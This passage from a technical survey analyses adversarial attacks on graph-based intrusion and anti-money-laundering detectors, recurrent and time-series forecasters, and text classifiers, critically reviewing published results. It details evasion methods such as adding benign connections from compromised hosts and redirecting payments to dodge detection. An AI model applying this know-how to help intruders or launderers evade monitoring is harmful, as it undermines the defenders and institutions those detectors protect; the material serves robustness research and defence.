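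In the money-laundering datasets of Heijmans and colleagues, more than 91% of transactions have at least one other transaction running in the same direction between the same two accounts. E-GraphSAGE would give every transaction in such a group the same score. A network that keeps a separate vector for each edge can score them differently, but its edge features are also more exposed to attack.

In Anomal-E, a graph network produces a vector for each edge, and a separate anomaly detector decides which vectors look unusual. Caville and colleagues train the network, a one-layer E-GraphSAGE, without labels. They shuffle the feature vectors among the edges to create a corrupted copy of the graph, and the network learns to produce edge vectors that distinguish the real graph from the copy.

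An attacker can compute the gradient of the training loss, but raising that loss may not change the detector's decision. Two of the four detectors tested, an isolation forest and a histogram method, use thresholds or bins, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker would need a differentiable substitute for these detectors, or an attack that does not use gradients.

### What one value of ε means for different features

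Flow features have very different scales, so researchers usually rescale them before training. Zhan and colleagues subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. An ε of 0.3 then means 0.3 standard deviations, which can be a large change to an individual connection. If byte counts have a standard deviation of 50,000, this is a change of 15,000 bytes, and FGSM could turn a connection of 600 bytes into one of −14,400 bytes.

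Anomal-E's original code uses L2 normalisation, which usually scales each feature vector to length 1. With 40 features, a typical entry is then about 0.16, compared with about 1 after standardisation. The same ε is therefore about six times as large relative to the data. Comparing the two networks at ε = 0.1 would give little evidence of which is more robust.

Many flow features also cannot move freely:

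- The protocol field contains a code, such as 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. A value of 6.4 has no meaning, and changing 6 to 17 replaces the protocol.
- The TCP flags field records which control signals occurred. A value of 2 means that a packet asked to open a connection, and 3 adds a request to close it. No traffic produces 2.3.
- Packet and byte counts depend on each other, because every packet contains at least a header. An attacker can't add packets and reduce the byte count unless the other packets shrink.
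- Some numbers depend on the other machine, such as the bytes it sends back.

An intruder can often increase a feature but not reduce it. Venturi and colleagues give the examples of adding delays to lengthen a connection, junk data to raise the byte count and junk packets to raise the packet count. Sending less might stop the intrusion from working. If FGSM lowers the byte count, the intruder may be unable to make that change, so an unrestricted FGSM test can overstate the danger.

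Edge features in other fields have their own constraints. In the molecular network of Gilmer and colleagues, one edge feature is the distance between two atoms. Suppose the distances between three atoms are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.9 units. FGSM with ε = 0.1 could change them to 0.9, 0.9 and 2.0, but no three points in space have those distances, because 0.9 + 0.9 is less than 2.0. Dilution would not protect this network, since it sums each atom's incoming messages instead of averaging them.

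### PGD on three intrusion detectors

Zhan and colleagues tested E-GraphSAGE, Anomal-E and the graph attention network CAGN-GAT on data combined from several public collections of flow records. Their white-box attack was PGD, not FGSM, so the results do not show the effect of a single signed step.

Precision is the share of reported attacks that are real, and recall is the share of real attacks that the network detects. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one. AUC is the probability that a random malicious item gets a higher score than a random benign one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for reporting an attack.

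| Network | ε | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | None | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| CAGN-GAT | None | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
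| | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Anomal-E | None | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Every measure for CAGN-GAT falls as the budget grows, as one would expect from a successful attack. It is less clear whether changes to edge features caused the decline, because Zhan and colleagues list CAGN-GAT as a network that represents nodes and not edges, and they do not specify which features PGD changed.

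### How recall and F1 can rise under attack

For the other two networks, the attack mostly caused false alarms. The published figures imply that about 470 of every 1,000 test items were malicious in the E-GraphSAGE test and about 210 in the Anomal-E test. These proportions give the following approximate counts.

| Network | ε | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
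| E-GraphSAGE | None | 390 | 80 | 25 |
| E-GraphSAGE | 0.7 | 428 | 42 | 230 |
| Anomal-E | None | 21 | 189 | 2 |
| Anomal-E | 0.10 | 210 | 0 | 790 |

At ε = 0.10, Anomal-E classified everything as an attack. This gave it perfect recall and doubled its F1 to 0.35, because it had missed nearly all the attacks in the unperturbed data. Always predicting "attack" would give the same F1. The accuracy of 0.81 on unperturbed data is also weak evidence of a good detector, since always predicting "benign" would give about 0.79.

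The attack probably has little effect on Anomal-E because Anomal-E is an anomaly detector, which flags whatever looks unusual. A large change in almost any direction can make a connection look unusual, so an attack that raises the encoder's loss may trigger more alarms. An intruder who wants to stay hidden needs to make malicious traffic look ordinary.

Under PGD at ε = 0.7, E-GraphSAGE missed about half as many malicious connections as it did without PGD. Its AUC hardly changed, which suggests that the scores of benign and malicious connections rose together and that a higher threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. Shared averages could produce this pattern, but Zhan and colleagues do not test that explanation.

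For Anomal-E, AUC reveals an effect that accuracy misses. At ε = 0.01, accuracy stayed at 0.81, but AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.74.

Whether these attacks succeeded depends on the attacker's goal. Hundreds of false alarms could overwhelm the people who check them, but they would not help an intruder avoid detection. A test of evasion should change only the malicious connections and measure how many the model still detects.

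### A robust network or a weak attack?

PGD at ε = 0.3 raised E-GraphSAGE's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91. The best possible attack on accuracy could not raise it, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. But PGD is designed to raise the loss, which can grow without accuracy falling if the model becomes more confident in a few wrong answers. The result could also come from overshoot, a poor step size or an error in the code. Zhan and colleagues do not report the number or size of the steps, or the loss they used against Anomal-E, so it is difficult to tell these causes apart.

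The accuracies without an attack differ between the attack tests and the main comparison on the combined dataset. E-GraphSAGE had an accuracy of 0.90 in the attack tests and 0.675 in the main comparison, while Anomal-E had 0.81 and 0.945. The attack tests probably used a different sample or setup, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Venturi and colleagues tested a feature attack that an intruder could carry out more easily. They increased the duration, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes and packet count of malicious connections, separately and in every combination, by fixed amounts from 1 to 1,024. On CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, the average detection rate of a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) fell close to 0.1 under the largest changes. The detection rates of the graph networks E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE fell very little on CTU-13 and did not fall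 at all on a second collection, ToN-IoT.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because LineGraphSAGE receives each connection's own features directly and was affected about as little. The attack may also have had little effect because it did not use gradients. A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so adding a few bytes can change its output. For a neural network with rescaled inputs, the same few bytes may be a tiny fraction of a standard deviation. A gradient attack with the same limits could have found more harmful combinations of changes.

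As of 2024, Venturi and colleagues had found only three earlier studies of adversarial attacks on graph-based intrusion detectors, all of which changed features. In the first, precision fell from 0.85 to 0.5, but the changes exceeded the limits on real traffic. In the second, the changes stayed within those limits, and F1 stayed at 0.99. In the third, the share of missed attacks rose from 4% to 7%.

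Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, conclude from such work that graph networks are relatively robust to feature attacks because these networks rely on the graph's structure. That may be true, but the evidence is modest. The second of the three earlier studies changed only packet size, by at most 200 bytes, and the time between packets, by at most two seconds.

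### Changing the weight of an edge

In some graphs, each edge has a weight that determines how much a neighbour counts in the average. FGSM can change this weight by ±ε as long as the result stays within a valid range, but this has a different effect from changing an edge feature.

Suppose a node has ten neighbours, each with a weight of 1, and the weighted average of their values is 1. Raising one neighbour's value by 0.5 raises the average by 0.05. If that neighbour's value is 5, raising its weight by 0.5 instead raises the average by 0.5 × (5 − 1)/10.5 = 0.19, almost four times as much. If its value is 1, the same as the average, changing its weight has no effect.

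A weight attack therefore works best on neighbours that differ strongly from the rest. It is more like adding or removing an edge than changing an edge's features, but it can still change the weights in small steps.

### Adding connections instead of changing them

An intruder can also open new connections. This doesn't change the malicious traffic, so the intrusion still works. Venturi and colleagues require the added traffic to look realistic and to get past filters, such as those that block forged addresses. They allow the intruder to add edges and nodes but not to delete them, because deletion would require access to the monitoring system.

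Adding a connection can change an endpoint's average feature value much more than a small ε can. Suppose an endpoint has one malicious connection with a standardised feature value of 3, and the intruder adds a benign connection with a value of 0. The average falls from 3 to 1.5. Getting the same drop by changing the feature itself would require ε = 1.5, more than twice the largest budget that Zhan and colleagues tested.

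In the main test by Venturi and colleagues, the intruder opened between 1 and 20 benign connections from every compromised endpoint to random destinations. One connection per endpoint was enough to make E-GraphSAGE miss most of the malicious connections in the botnet data. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, but its detection rate fell below 0.5 in most of the botnet tests when the intruder opened more than five per endpoint.

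Adding one connection per endpoint is a larger attack than it sounds, because the graphs use a separate node for each combination of address and port. The test data for Neris, one of the botnets, have 13,755 compromised endpoints and 20,284 malicious connections, so the intruder added about two new connections for every three existing malicious ones.

The denial-of-service data in ToN-IoT were an exception, because the added connections hardly affected either network. Venturi and colleagues suggest that 202 compromised endpoints gave the intruder too little influence. Dilution may also have contributed, since these endpoints averaged 23 malicious connections each, compared with 1.5 for Neris. But even 20 new connections per endpoint did little harm, so dilution alone does not explain the result.

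Two variations of the attack were less reliable. When the intruder opened more malicious connections, detection usually fell at first but sometimes recovered as the number of connections grew, probably because they formed a recognisable pattern. Adding new nodes seriously weakened E-GraphSAGE only when the intruder added about 100 or more.

Zhan and colleagues also tested structural changes. Removing 30% of the edges left E-GraphSAGE's accuracy at 0.90. This fits the model's use of averages, since a random 70% of a host's connections usually have about the same average as all of them. Injecting nodes at the highest setting tested, 20%, reduced accuracy to 0.73, the same as PGD at ε = 0.7, and reduced AUC to 0.78, while PGD left it at 0.90. Zhan and colleagues conclude that PGD did more damage than structural attacks, but for E-GraphSAGE that conclusion depends on the measure used.

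Galli and colleagues used added connections to train a more robust version of E-GraphSAGE. They took benign connections from the training data, moved both ends to nodes with very few connections, and added the results to the graph as further benign examples. They chose these nodes because nodes with few connections are easier to attack, as expected from dilution.

After retraining, the average detection rate on the Menti botnet under the attack with benign connections rose from 0.027 to 0.926. Performance without an attack stayed about the same, with average F1 on CTU-13 going from 0.959 to 0.962. The improvement was smaller on other types of intrusion, and none of the retrained detectors caught everything. The training examples closely resembled the attack in the test, so the result does not show that the detectors would withstand a different attack.

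### Rewiring payments between accounts

Heijmans and colleagues' attack on transaction graphs uses gradients to change the graph's structure. The attacker knows the model's parameters and may redirect a limited number of payments to other accounts. Each redirected payment keeps its sender and features, which fits a money launderer who reroutes outgoing payments.

Heijmans and colleagues use an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. Each column contains −1 for the sender, +1 for the recipient and 0 for every other account. The adjacency matrix from the earlier edge attacks has only one entry for each pair of accounts, so it can't show that an attack redirected one payment and left five others between the same accounts in place.

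The search then works like the relaxed PGD attack on edge flips. Each payment gets a probability of being redirected, and every possible new recipient gets a share of that probability. The resulting probabilities for each recipient replace the +1 in the payment's column. If a payment to B has a 40% chance of being redirected, split 3 to 1 between C and D, the entries become 0.6 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. At the end, the attacker draws several complete sets of redirected payments and keeps the one that harms detection most.

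With a million payments and 100,000 accounts, the full attack would have to store about 100 billion scores. For large graphs, Heijmans and colleagues therefore work on a small block of payments and recipients at a time, as PR-BCD does for ordinary edges.

They also add a penalty for changing the number of short cycles, in which money returns to its starting account after two or three payments. A bank could monitor these counts, so an attack that changed them noticeably would be easier to detect.

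Heijmans and colleagues report that the learned attacks reduced detection performance substantially more than attacks without learning did, and that training on attacked graphs consistently improved robustness. A network that keeps each payment's own features can therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that leaves those features unchanged. The attacker in these tests could redirect any payment in the graph, including strangers' payments, so a real launderer would probably do less damage.

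## How does the method behave on recurrent networks and time series?

FGSM runs unchanged on a time series. But on a recurrent network, old readings often have so little influence that changing them achieves almost nothing, and the attack's effect then stops growing with the length of the series. In published tests, one signed step makes predictions substantially worse. Iterative attacks are much stronger than FGSM on some networks but barely stronger on others. Making the attack realistic is harder than running it, because the formula may require an attacker to change the same past reading in two directions at once or to know future values.

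### Unfolding a network over time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step to update a vector called its state. To compute gradients, software unfolds the network, treating 100 time steps as 100 layers that share weights. Backpropagation then runs from the last layer to the first and gives a gradient for the input at each step.

A reading 30 steps before the end can affect the final state only through the 30 updates that follow. Its gradient therefore contains a product of 30 factors, each measuring how strongly one state depends on the state before it. Factors below 1 shrink the gradient, and factors above 1 enlarge it.

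Goodfellow and colleagues list LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) among the models that designers build to behave "in very linear ways". An LSTM's memory cell shows what they mean:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here gₜ is the new content, a number between −1 and 1. The forget gate fₜ and input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current reading and its previous output. With the gates fixed, the cell is a linear function of the new content. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is similar but has fewer gates.

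### A linear recurrence over 100 steps

Take a network with one input and a fixed memory factor of 0.9:

hₜ = 0.9 · hₜ₋₁ + w · xₜ

After 100 steps, the last reading has weight w in the final state, the one before it 0.9w, and the first 0.9⁹⁹w, which is about 0.00003w. FGSM moves every reading by ε in the harmful direction, so the final state shifts by

ε|w| · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹⁹) ≈ 10 · ε|w|

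The last ten readings contribute 6.5 of this 10, or 65%. The first fifty contribute about 0.5%.

A logistic model that reads all 100 values at once, with weights of average size |w|, would shift by 100 · ε|w|, and by twice as much for 200 values. The recurrence's shift stays at 10 · ε|w| however long the series is. The table gives the shift for other memory factors, in units of ε|w|.

| Memory factor | Shift after 100 steps | Shift after 200 steps | Share from the last ten of 100 steps |
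|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 65% |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 86.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 10% |

A network with a long memory is therefore more exposed to FGSM than one with a short memory, if their weights are the same size. With a factor of 1, the network behaves exactly like the flat model.

### Equal steps for unequal readings

FGSM changes the first reading by as much as the last, although the last has about 34,000 times the influence. This doesn't weaken the attack under the max-norm budget, but under other budgets most of the change is wasted. The FGSM change has a Euclidean length of 10ε and shifts the state by 10ε|w|. A change of the same length that follows the gradient itself would shift the state by 22.9ε|w|, though it would change the last reading by 4.4ε, which exceeds the max-norm limit of ε. If an attacker can alter only ten readings, altering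 the last ten has the most effect.

The useless changes can also make the attack easier to detect, since a person or a filter has 100 altered readings to notice instead of ten. How odd the changes look depends on the network's weights. In this recurrence, all the gradients have the same sign, so FGSM shifts every reading by the same amount and the curve keeps its shape. If a network responds to differences between neighbouring readings, its gradients alternate in sign and FGSM produces a jagged line.

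### What the gates do to the gradient

In a real LSTM, the gates depend on the readings, so an attack changes them. The gates also saturate, which means their slope shrinks as their value approaches 0 or 1. The slope of a gate is its value times one minus its value, so it falls from 0.25 at a value of 0.5 to 0.0099 at 0.01 or 0.99.

Suppose an input gate is at 0.01, so the cell takes in almost nothing from a reading, and the signed step would open the gate to 0.5. A linear estimate from the gradient at the original input gives a rise only to about 0.06. This underestimate does not by itself harm FGSM, because the sign is still correct.

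The gradient's sign can give the wrong direction for a full step when one reading affects both the gate and the new content. For example, a step might open the gate from 0.01 to 0.5 while lowering the content from 0.5 to −0.42. Near the original reading, the product of the two rises, so an attacker who wants to raise the cell state steps in this direction. By the end of the step, however, the product has fallen from +0.005 to −0.21. Several shorter steps could have stopped near the peak.

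A nearly closed forget gate removes most of the influence of earlier readings. With forget gates of 0.1, the gradient with respect to a reading more than about 45 steps back rounds to zero in single precision, so FGSM does not change that reading. This usually does not weaken the attack, but if a large enough change to the input would open the gates, the network has a vulnerability that cannot be detected from the gradient.

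### LSTM and GRU classifiers

If an LSTM were linear within the budget, PGD would do no better than one signed step. Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) provide a test of this on network traffic in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*. They sorted flow records by time and by the two machines involved, cut them into overlapping windows of five records, and trained an LSTM and a GRU with 64 units each to assign each window to one of ten classes. The budgets for numeric features are in standard deviations, and the accuracies come from a subset of the test data.

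| Attack | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 96% | about 96% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 60.5% | 51.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 32.8% | 35.2% |

At ε = 0.10, PGD lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 28 points more than FGSM did, and the GRU's by 16 points more. Neither network is close to linear over that distance. At ε = 0.03, the article's text and table give different figures, but both show a smaller gap between the attacks than at 0.10, as one would expect if curvature causes the gap.

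The LSTM appears more robust than the GRU by nine points under FGSM, but the GRU leads by two points under PGD. The two-point difference is small enough that another training run might reverse it.

Five steps are few for a test of memory, because with a memory factor of 0.9 the oldest reading still has 66% of the newest one's influence. An LSTM that receives only one time step has no earlier state to remember. Maseno and colleagues also cut the data into overlapping windows before splitting the windows at random into training and test sets. Neighbouring windows share four of their five records, so the 96% on clean data probably overstates the model's performance.

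*Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues, 2025) uses longer sequences, each with 24 hourly readings of a household's electricity use. It tests an LSTM and a transformer, a network that relates all time steps to each other directly. The paper reports that PGD did more harm than FGSM and reduced accuracy by over 10%. Its version of PGD takes steps of size ε and never projects the result back, so ten steps can move a reading by up to 10ε, compared with ε for FGSM. This larger budget may explain the whole difference. The attack also poisons training data. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data, and in this study some clients trained on perturbed readings.

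### Convolutional classifiers on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad test of FGSM on time series in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, using a convolutional ResNet rather than a recurrent network. They trained a ResNet on each of 85 public datasets and attacked the test series without using the true labels. At ε = 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, reduced it by 56.9%.

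The adversarial series also fooled a second convolutional network that was not used to compute them. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM, so BIM's advantage over FGSM was much smaller after transfer.

On FordA, a set of engine recordings with 500 readings each, FGSM stopped fooling the network at larger perturbation budgets, while BIM brought its accuracy close to zero. FGSM overshot here in the same way described earlier for images.

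Short series were harder to attack. One dataset with only 24 readings per series was the second hardest and needed an ε of at least 0.3. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain that fewer readings leave the attacker less room for change, as the flat linear model predicts. But this ResNet averages its features over time before it classifies, so a longer series adds more altered readings but also divides by a larger number, much as a graph network dilutes a change to one neighbour. Judging by the filter lengths, each averaged feature depends on about 40 neighbouring readings, so length should matter mainly below 40. Other properties of the data matter too, since three of the six hardest datasets were simulated.

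### One reading in many windows

A forecasting model reads a window of recent readings and predicts the next ones, then moves the window forward by one step. With windows of 96 readings, each reading appears in up to 96 windows. FGSM computes a separate perturbation for each window, so it may add ε to Monday's noon reading in one window and subtract ε from the same reading in the next. No attacker can do that to a real sensor, because a reading stays fixed once the system has recorded it.

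In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) require a single perturbation per time stamp. For each reading, their attack, MI-TGAM, adds up the gradients from all the windows containing it and takes the sign of a running average of these sums. It repeats this ten times. To make FGSM and other attacks meet the same requirement, they computed a perturbation for every window, then picked one at random for each reading.

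The table shows how much each attack raised the mean squared error on a dataset of electricity consumption. Each attack could change a value by up to 10%.

| Attack | FreTS (simple layers) | SegRNN (recurrent) | TimesNet (convolutional) | iTransformer (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.8% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| BIM | 8.8% | 8.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 6.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| MI-TGAM | 15.5% | 14.8% | 24.2% | 55.6% |

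FGSM's figures are low partly because a perturbation that works on one window may not work on neighbouring windows. The recurrent model was not unusually robust to FGSM.

PGD did worse than FGSM on every model. This is usually a warning sign, but PGD's settings probably explain it here. PGD started at a random point between −ε and +ε and took ten steps of ε/10, so it could move each reading by at most ε. If the gradient keeps its sign throughout, a reading that starts at −0.5ε ends at +0.5ε, and readings end at 0.75ε on average. PGD should then have about three-quarters of FGSM's effect. On FreTS, its effect was 72% to 75% of FGSM's on all three datasets that Su and colleagues used.

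BIM starts from the original reading and changes it by the full ε only if the gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. Its results for SegRNN match FGSM's almost exactly on all three datasets, so the loss of this recurrent forecaster was probably close to linear over a 10% change. That fits Goodfellow's remark, but the LSTM's result in the intrusion test does not. The two tests differ in task, data, scale and network, so neither supports a conclusion about recurrent networks in general.

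### An attacker who cannot see the future

A forecast's loss is computed by comparing the forecast with the values that follow, so FGSM needs true future values, which a real attacker does not have at the time of the attack. MI-TGAM needs even more of them, because it chooses the change to one reading using windows that end as many as 95 steps later and outcomes as many as 191 steps later, or nearly eight days with hourly data. It keeps past readings fixed but uses future values that would still be unknown, so its results are an upper limit on what an attacker working in real time could do with the same method.

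The model's own forecast is a natural substitute for the true future. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use it as the reference in their untargeted attacks and push the new forecast away from it. With this reference, plain FGSM returns the input unchanged. The forecast at the original input equals the reference, so the squared error is at its minimum, zero, and its gradient is also zero. A random start avoids this problem because it changes the forecast before the gradient is computed.

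The attacker can also use the gradient to raise or lower the forecast itself, or to move it toward a target, such as the original forecast turned upside down or with a steady drift added. Zhang and colleagues found that targets that changed the whole forecast were easier to reach than targets that changed only a few steps.

### Large pretrained forecasters

The models in that study are foundation models, which developers train on many kinds of series to forecast new ones without further training. Zhang and co-authors tested six of them on eight datasets, using PGD and attacks that only query the model, but did not report results for FGSM. They limited both the size of each change and the share of readings an attack could change.

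The readings nearest the forecast most often had the largest gradients, as in the linear recurrence, although most of these models are transformers. But length had the opposite effect. When the attacker could change half the readings, extending the input from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold, while the number of changed readings grew only fourfold. A transformer connects old readings directly to the output, so their influence need not fade.

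PGD raised the error of one model, TimesFM, by 15 to 49 times its original size, depending on the dataset, but raised that of another, TimeMoE, by only 4% to 81%. On all eight datasets, SimBA, an attack that tries random directions and keeps those that help, did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did. This suggests that gradient masking made TimeMoE look more robust to PGD than it is. The paper suggests that the masking comes from TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to only some parts of the network. FGSM would very likely have overestimated this model's robustness too.

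### State-space models

A state-space model updates its state with a matrix, sₜ = A·sₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, which is the linear recurrence above with many numbers in place of one. Nonlinear functions act between layers, not inside the recurrence. FGSM should therefore be more likely to find nearly the worst perturbation for this design than for other recurrent designs, but the published tests use PGD instead.

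Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied Spacetime, a forecaster of this type. They derived bounds on the error under attack and found that instability makes the model more vulnerable. In the scalar example, for instance, FGSM with a memory factor of 1.05 would shift the state by about 2,600 · ε|w| after 100 steps, and the oldest readings would have the most influence.

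They also built an attack that needs no access to the forecaster and computes no gradients. It assumes that the output is roughly linear in the input near any given series, and it caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. This result supports the assumption of local linearity, but it is weaker evidence about PGD, because PGD may not get far in small steps.

A linear recurrence gives no protection by itself. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024) tested a state-space model called S4. After ordinary training, the model classified 21% of a difficult set of small images correctly, but none under ten-step PGD.

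### Scale and smoothness

As with flow features, a single ε makes little sense for channels on different scales. Su and co-authors set a limit of 10% of each value, which adapts to every channel but prevents a reading of zero from changing. Their printed formula also multiplies the sign of the gradient by the reading instead of its absolute value, so the step would be in the wrong direction for negative readings.

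Zhang and co-authors multiply ε by the variance of the series. Variance is in squared units, so switching from kilowatts to watts makes the readings 1,000 times as large and the permitted change a million times as large. Unless the data are normalised first, the same ε gives a mild attack on one series and an absurdly large one on another.

Many physical signals are also smooth. A room's temperature does not rise and fall by a degree in alternate minutes, but FGSM can produce that pattern, with jumps of up to 2ε between adjacent readings. A defender could cancel the pattern by averaging each adjacent pair, but this would not remove a constant offset.

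An attack can keep a more natural shape without losing much of its effect. Su and colleagues tested one method that keeps the altered window similar in shape to the original, as measured by the angle between the two vectors. On a dataset of electrical transformer readings, it raised the error by 5.5% on average, compared with 6.3% for BIM.

Anand and Pappas replace ε with a detector, and their attacker may make any change that does not trigger it. The detector could be, for instance, a network trained to reconstruct normal readings, which raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is too large. The attack takes gradient steps until the next one would set off the alarm. A tester could limit FGSM similarly by increasing ε until just before the alarm, but FGSM's pointless changes to old readings would then make detection more likely.

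## What happens when the sequence is made of words or other tokens?

FGSM can move a token's embedding, but the moved vector usually belongs to no token, and rounding it to the nearest one often returns the original. Attackers who need real text therefore use the gradient to rank possible replacements instead of taking a small step. A few replacements chosen this way can fool a model, but the ranking is sometimes wrong because every replacement is a large jump in the embedding space, and the top-ranked replacement may change the text's meaning. Other researchers perturb only the embeddings. They can use this to test or train a model, but it doesn't produce text that anyone could send.

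### A step that ends between tokens

Suppose a model represents each token by two numbers, and a text contains a token with embedding (1, 0). The alternative tokens are A at (0, 1) and B at (1, −1.2). If the gradient of the loss is (0.2, −1) and ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the embedding to (1.1, −0.1). This point is 0.14 from the original token, 1.1 from B and 1.6 from A, so rounding to the nearest token leaves the text unchanged.

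A larger ε would eventually reach another token. If δ is the difference between a new token's embedding and the original one, and s holds the signs of the gradient, the moved vector is closer to the new token than to the original only if

ε · (s·δ) > ½ × (length of δ)²

For B, s·δ is 1.2 and half the squared length is 0.72, so ε must be above 0.6.

Rounding also ignores which token does the most harm. Suppose the vocabulary has a third alternative, C, at (1.4, 0.1). With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves the embedding to (1.3, −0.3), and C becomes the nearest token. But according to the gradient, replacing the original token with C would slightly lower the loss.

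The attacker can avoid rounding by scoring each candidate token directly. Replacing embedding e with e′ changes the loss by approximately g·(e′ − e), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e.

| Token | Embedding e′ | e′ − e | Score g·(e′ − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.2 |
| B | (1, −1.2) | (0, −1.2) | 1.2 |
| C | (1.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | −0.02 |

The score selects B. The score doesn't contain ε, so the budget is the number of tokens replaced, as in the greedy attacks on graph edges.

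### Matching the signs of the gradient

An early attack on text kept the signs from FGSM but gave up the fixed step. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that FGSM applies to a recurrent network as long as its loss is differentiable and its inputs are continuous. For words, they use this procedure:

1. Choose a word in the text.
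2. Compute the gradient of the current class's score with respect to the word's embedding, and keep only the signs.
3. For every word in the dictionary, subtract its embedding from the original word's embedding and take the signs of the result.
4. Replace the original word with the one whose signs best match those of the gradient.
5. Repeat with other words until the predicted class changes.

The order of subtraction in the third step matters because moving along the gradient would raise the current class's score. The paper's pseudocode has the correct order, but its text appears to reverse it. The rule also doesn't account for how far each coordinate moves, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 1.

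The first experiment attacked an LSTM that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. The LSTM had a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack made it misclassify all 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review was 71.06 words long. In one review, the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent" in the sentence "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The new sentence is ungrammatical, but a person would still read it as negative.

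The attack keeps replacing words until the class changes, so the number of changed words is more informative than the 100% error rate. The network had also trained on these reviews and classified all of them correctly before the attack. Its accuracy on new reviews was 78.21%. Papernot and his co-authors report no comparison with random replacements, so the result does not show how much the gradient helped.

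Their second experiment used numbers instead of words, so they didn't need rounding. They trained a small recurrent network on 100 synthetic pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five input values and three output values per step. To alter one output step, they looked for inputs that strongly affected that step and had little effect on the others. In the example they show, large changes to two input values altered two chosen output values, one at step 5 and one at step 8. They leave a quantitative evaluation to future work.

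### Rounding moved embeddings back to words

Projected FGSM, the more literal adaptation, applies FGSM to the embeddings and replaces each result with the nearest word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, describe the 2016 attack this way, although that attack's published algorithm compares signs and never looks for the nearest word. They object that projection may choose an irrelevant word, since words with similar embeddings need not have similar meanings. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) adds that changing every word at once can produce "word salad".

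The names are confusing here too. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an evaluation of attacks on text, uses "FGM" for the version that takes the sign of the gradient and "FGVM" for the version that uses the gradient itself. Other papers use "FGM" for the version without signs.

*TextBugger* (2018) tested projected FGSM on two sets of movie reviews, MR and IMDB, whose reviews average 32 and 216 words. It also tested DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary, with the same rounding. The paper's own attack finds important words and makes small edits to them, such as writing "foolish" with a zero or splitting "awful" in two. The table shows each attack's success rate.

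| Classifier | Reviews | Random changes | FGSM, rounded | DeepFool, rounded | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MR | 2.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 92.7% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 2.7% | 41.1% | 30.0% | 95.2% |
| Convolutional network | MR | 1.5% | 25.7% | 28.5% | 85.1% |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 1.3% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 90.5% |
| LSTM | MR | 1.8% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 80.2% |
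| LSTM | IMDB | 0.8% | 31.5% | 26.3% | 86.7% |

Projected FGSM did far better than random changes, so the rounding preserved some of the gradient's information. But it failed on most reviews even with logistic regression, where the cause is probably the rounding rather than a bad gradient.

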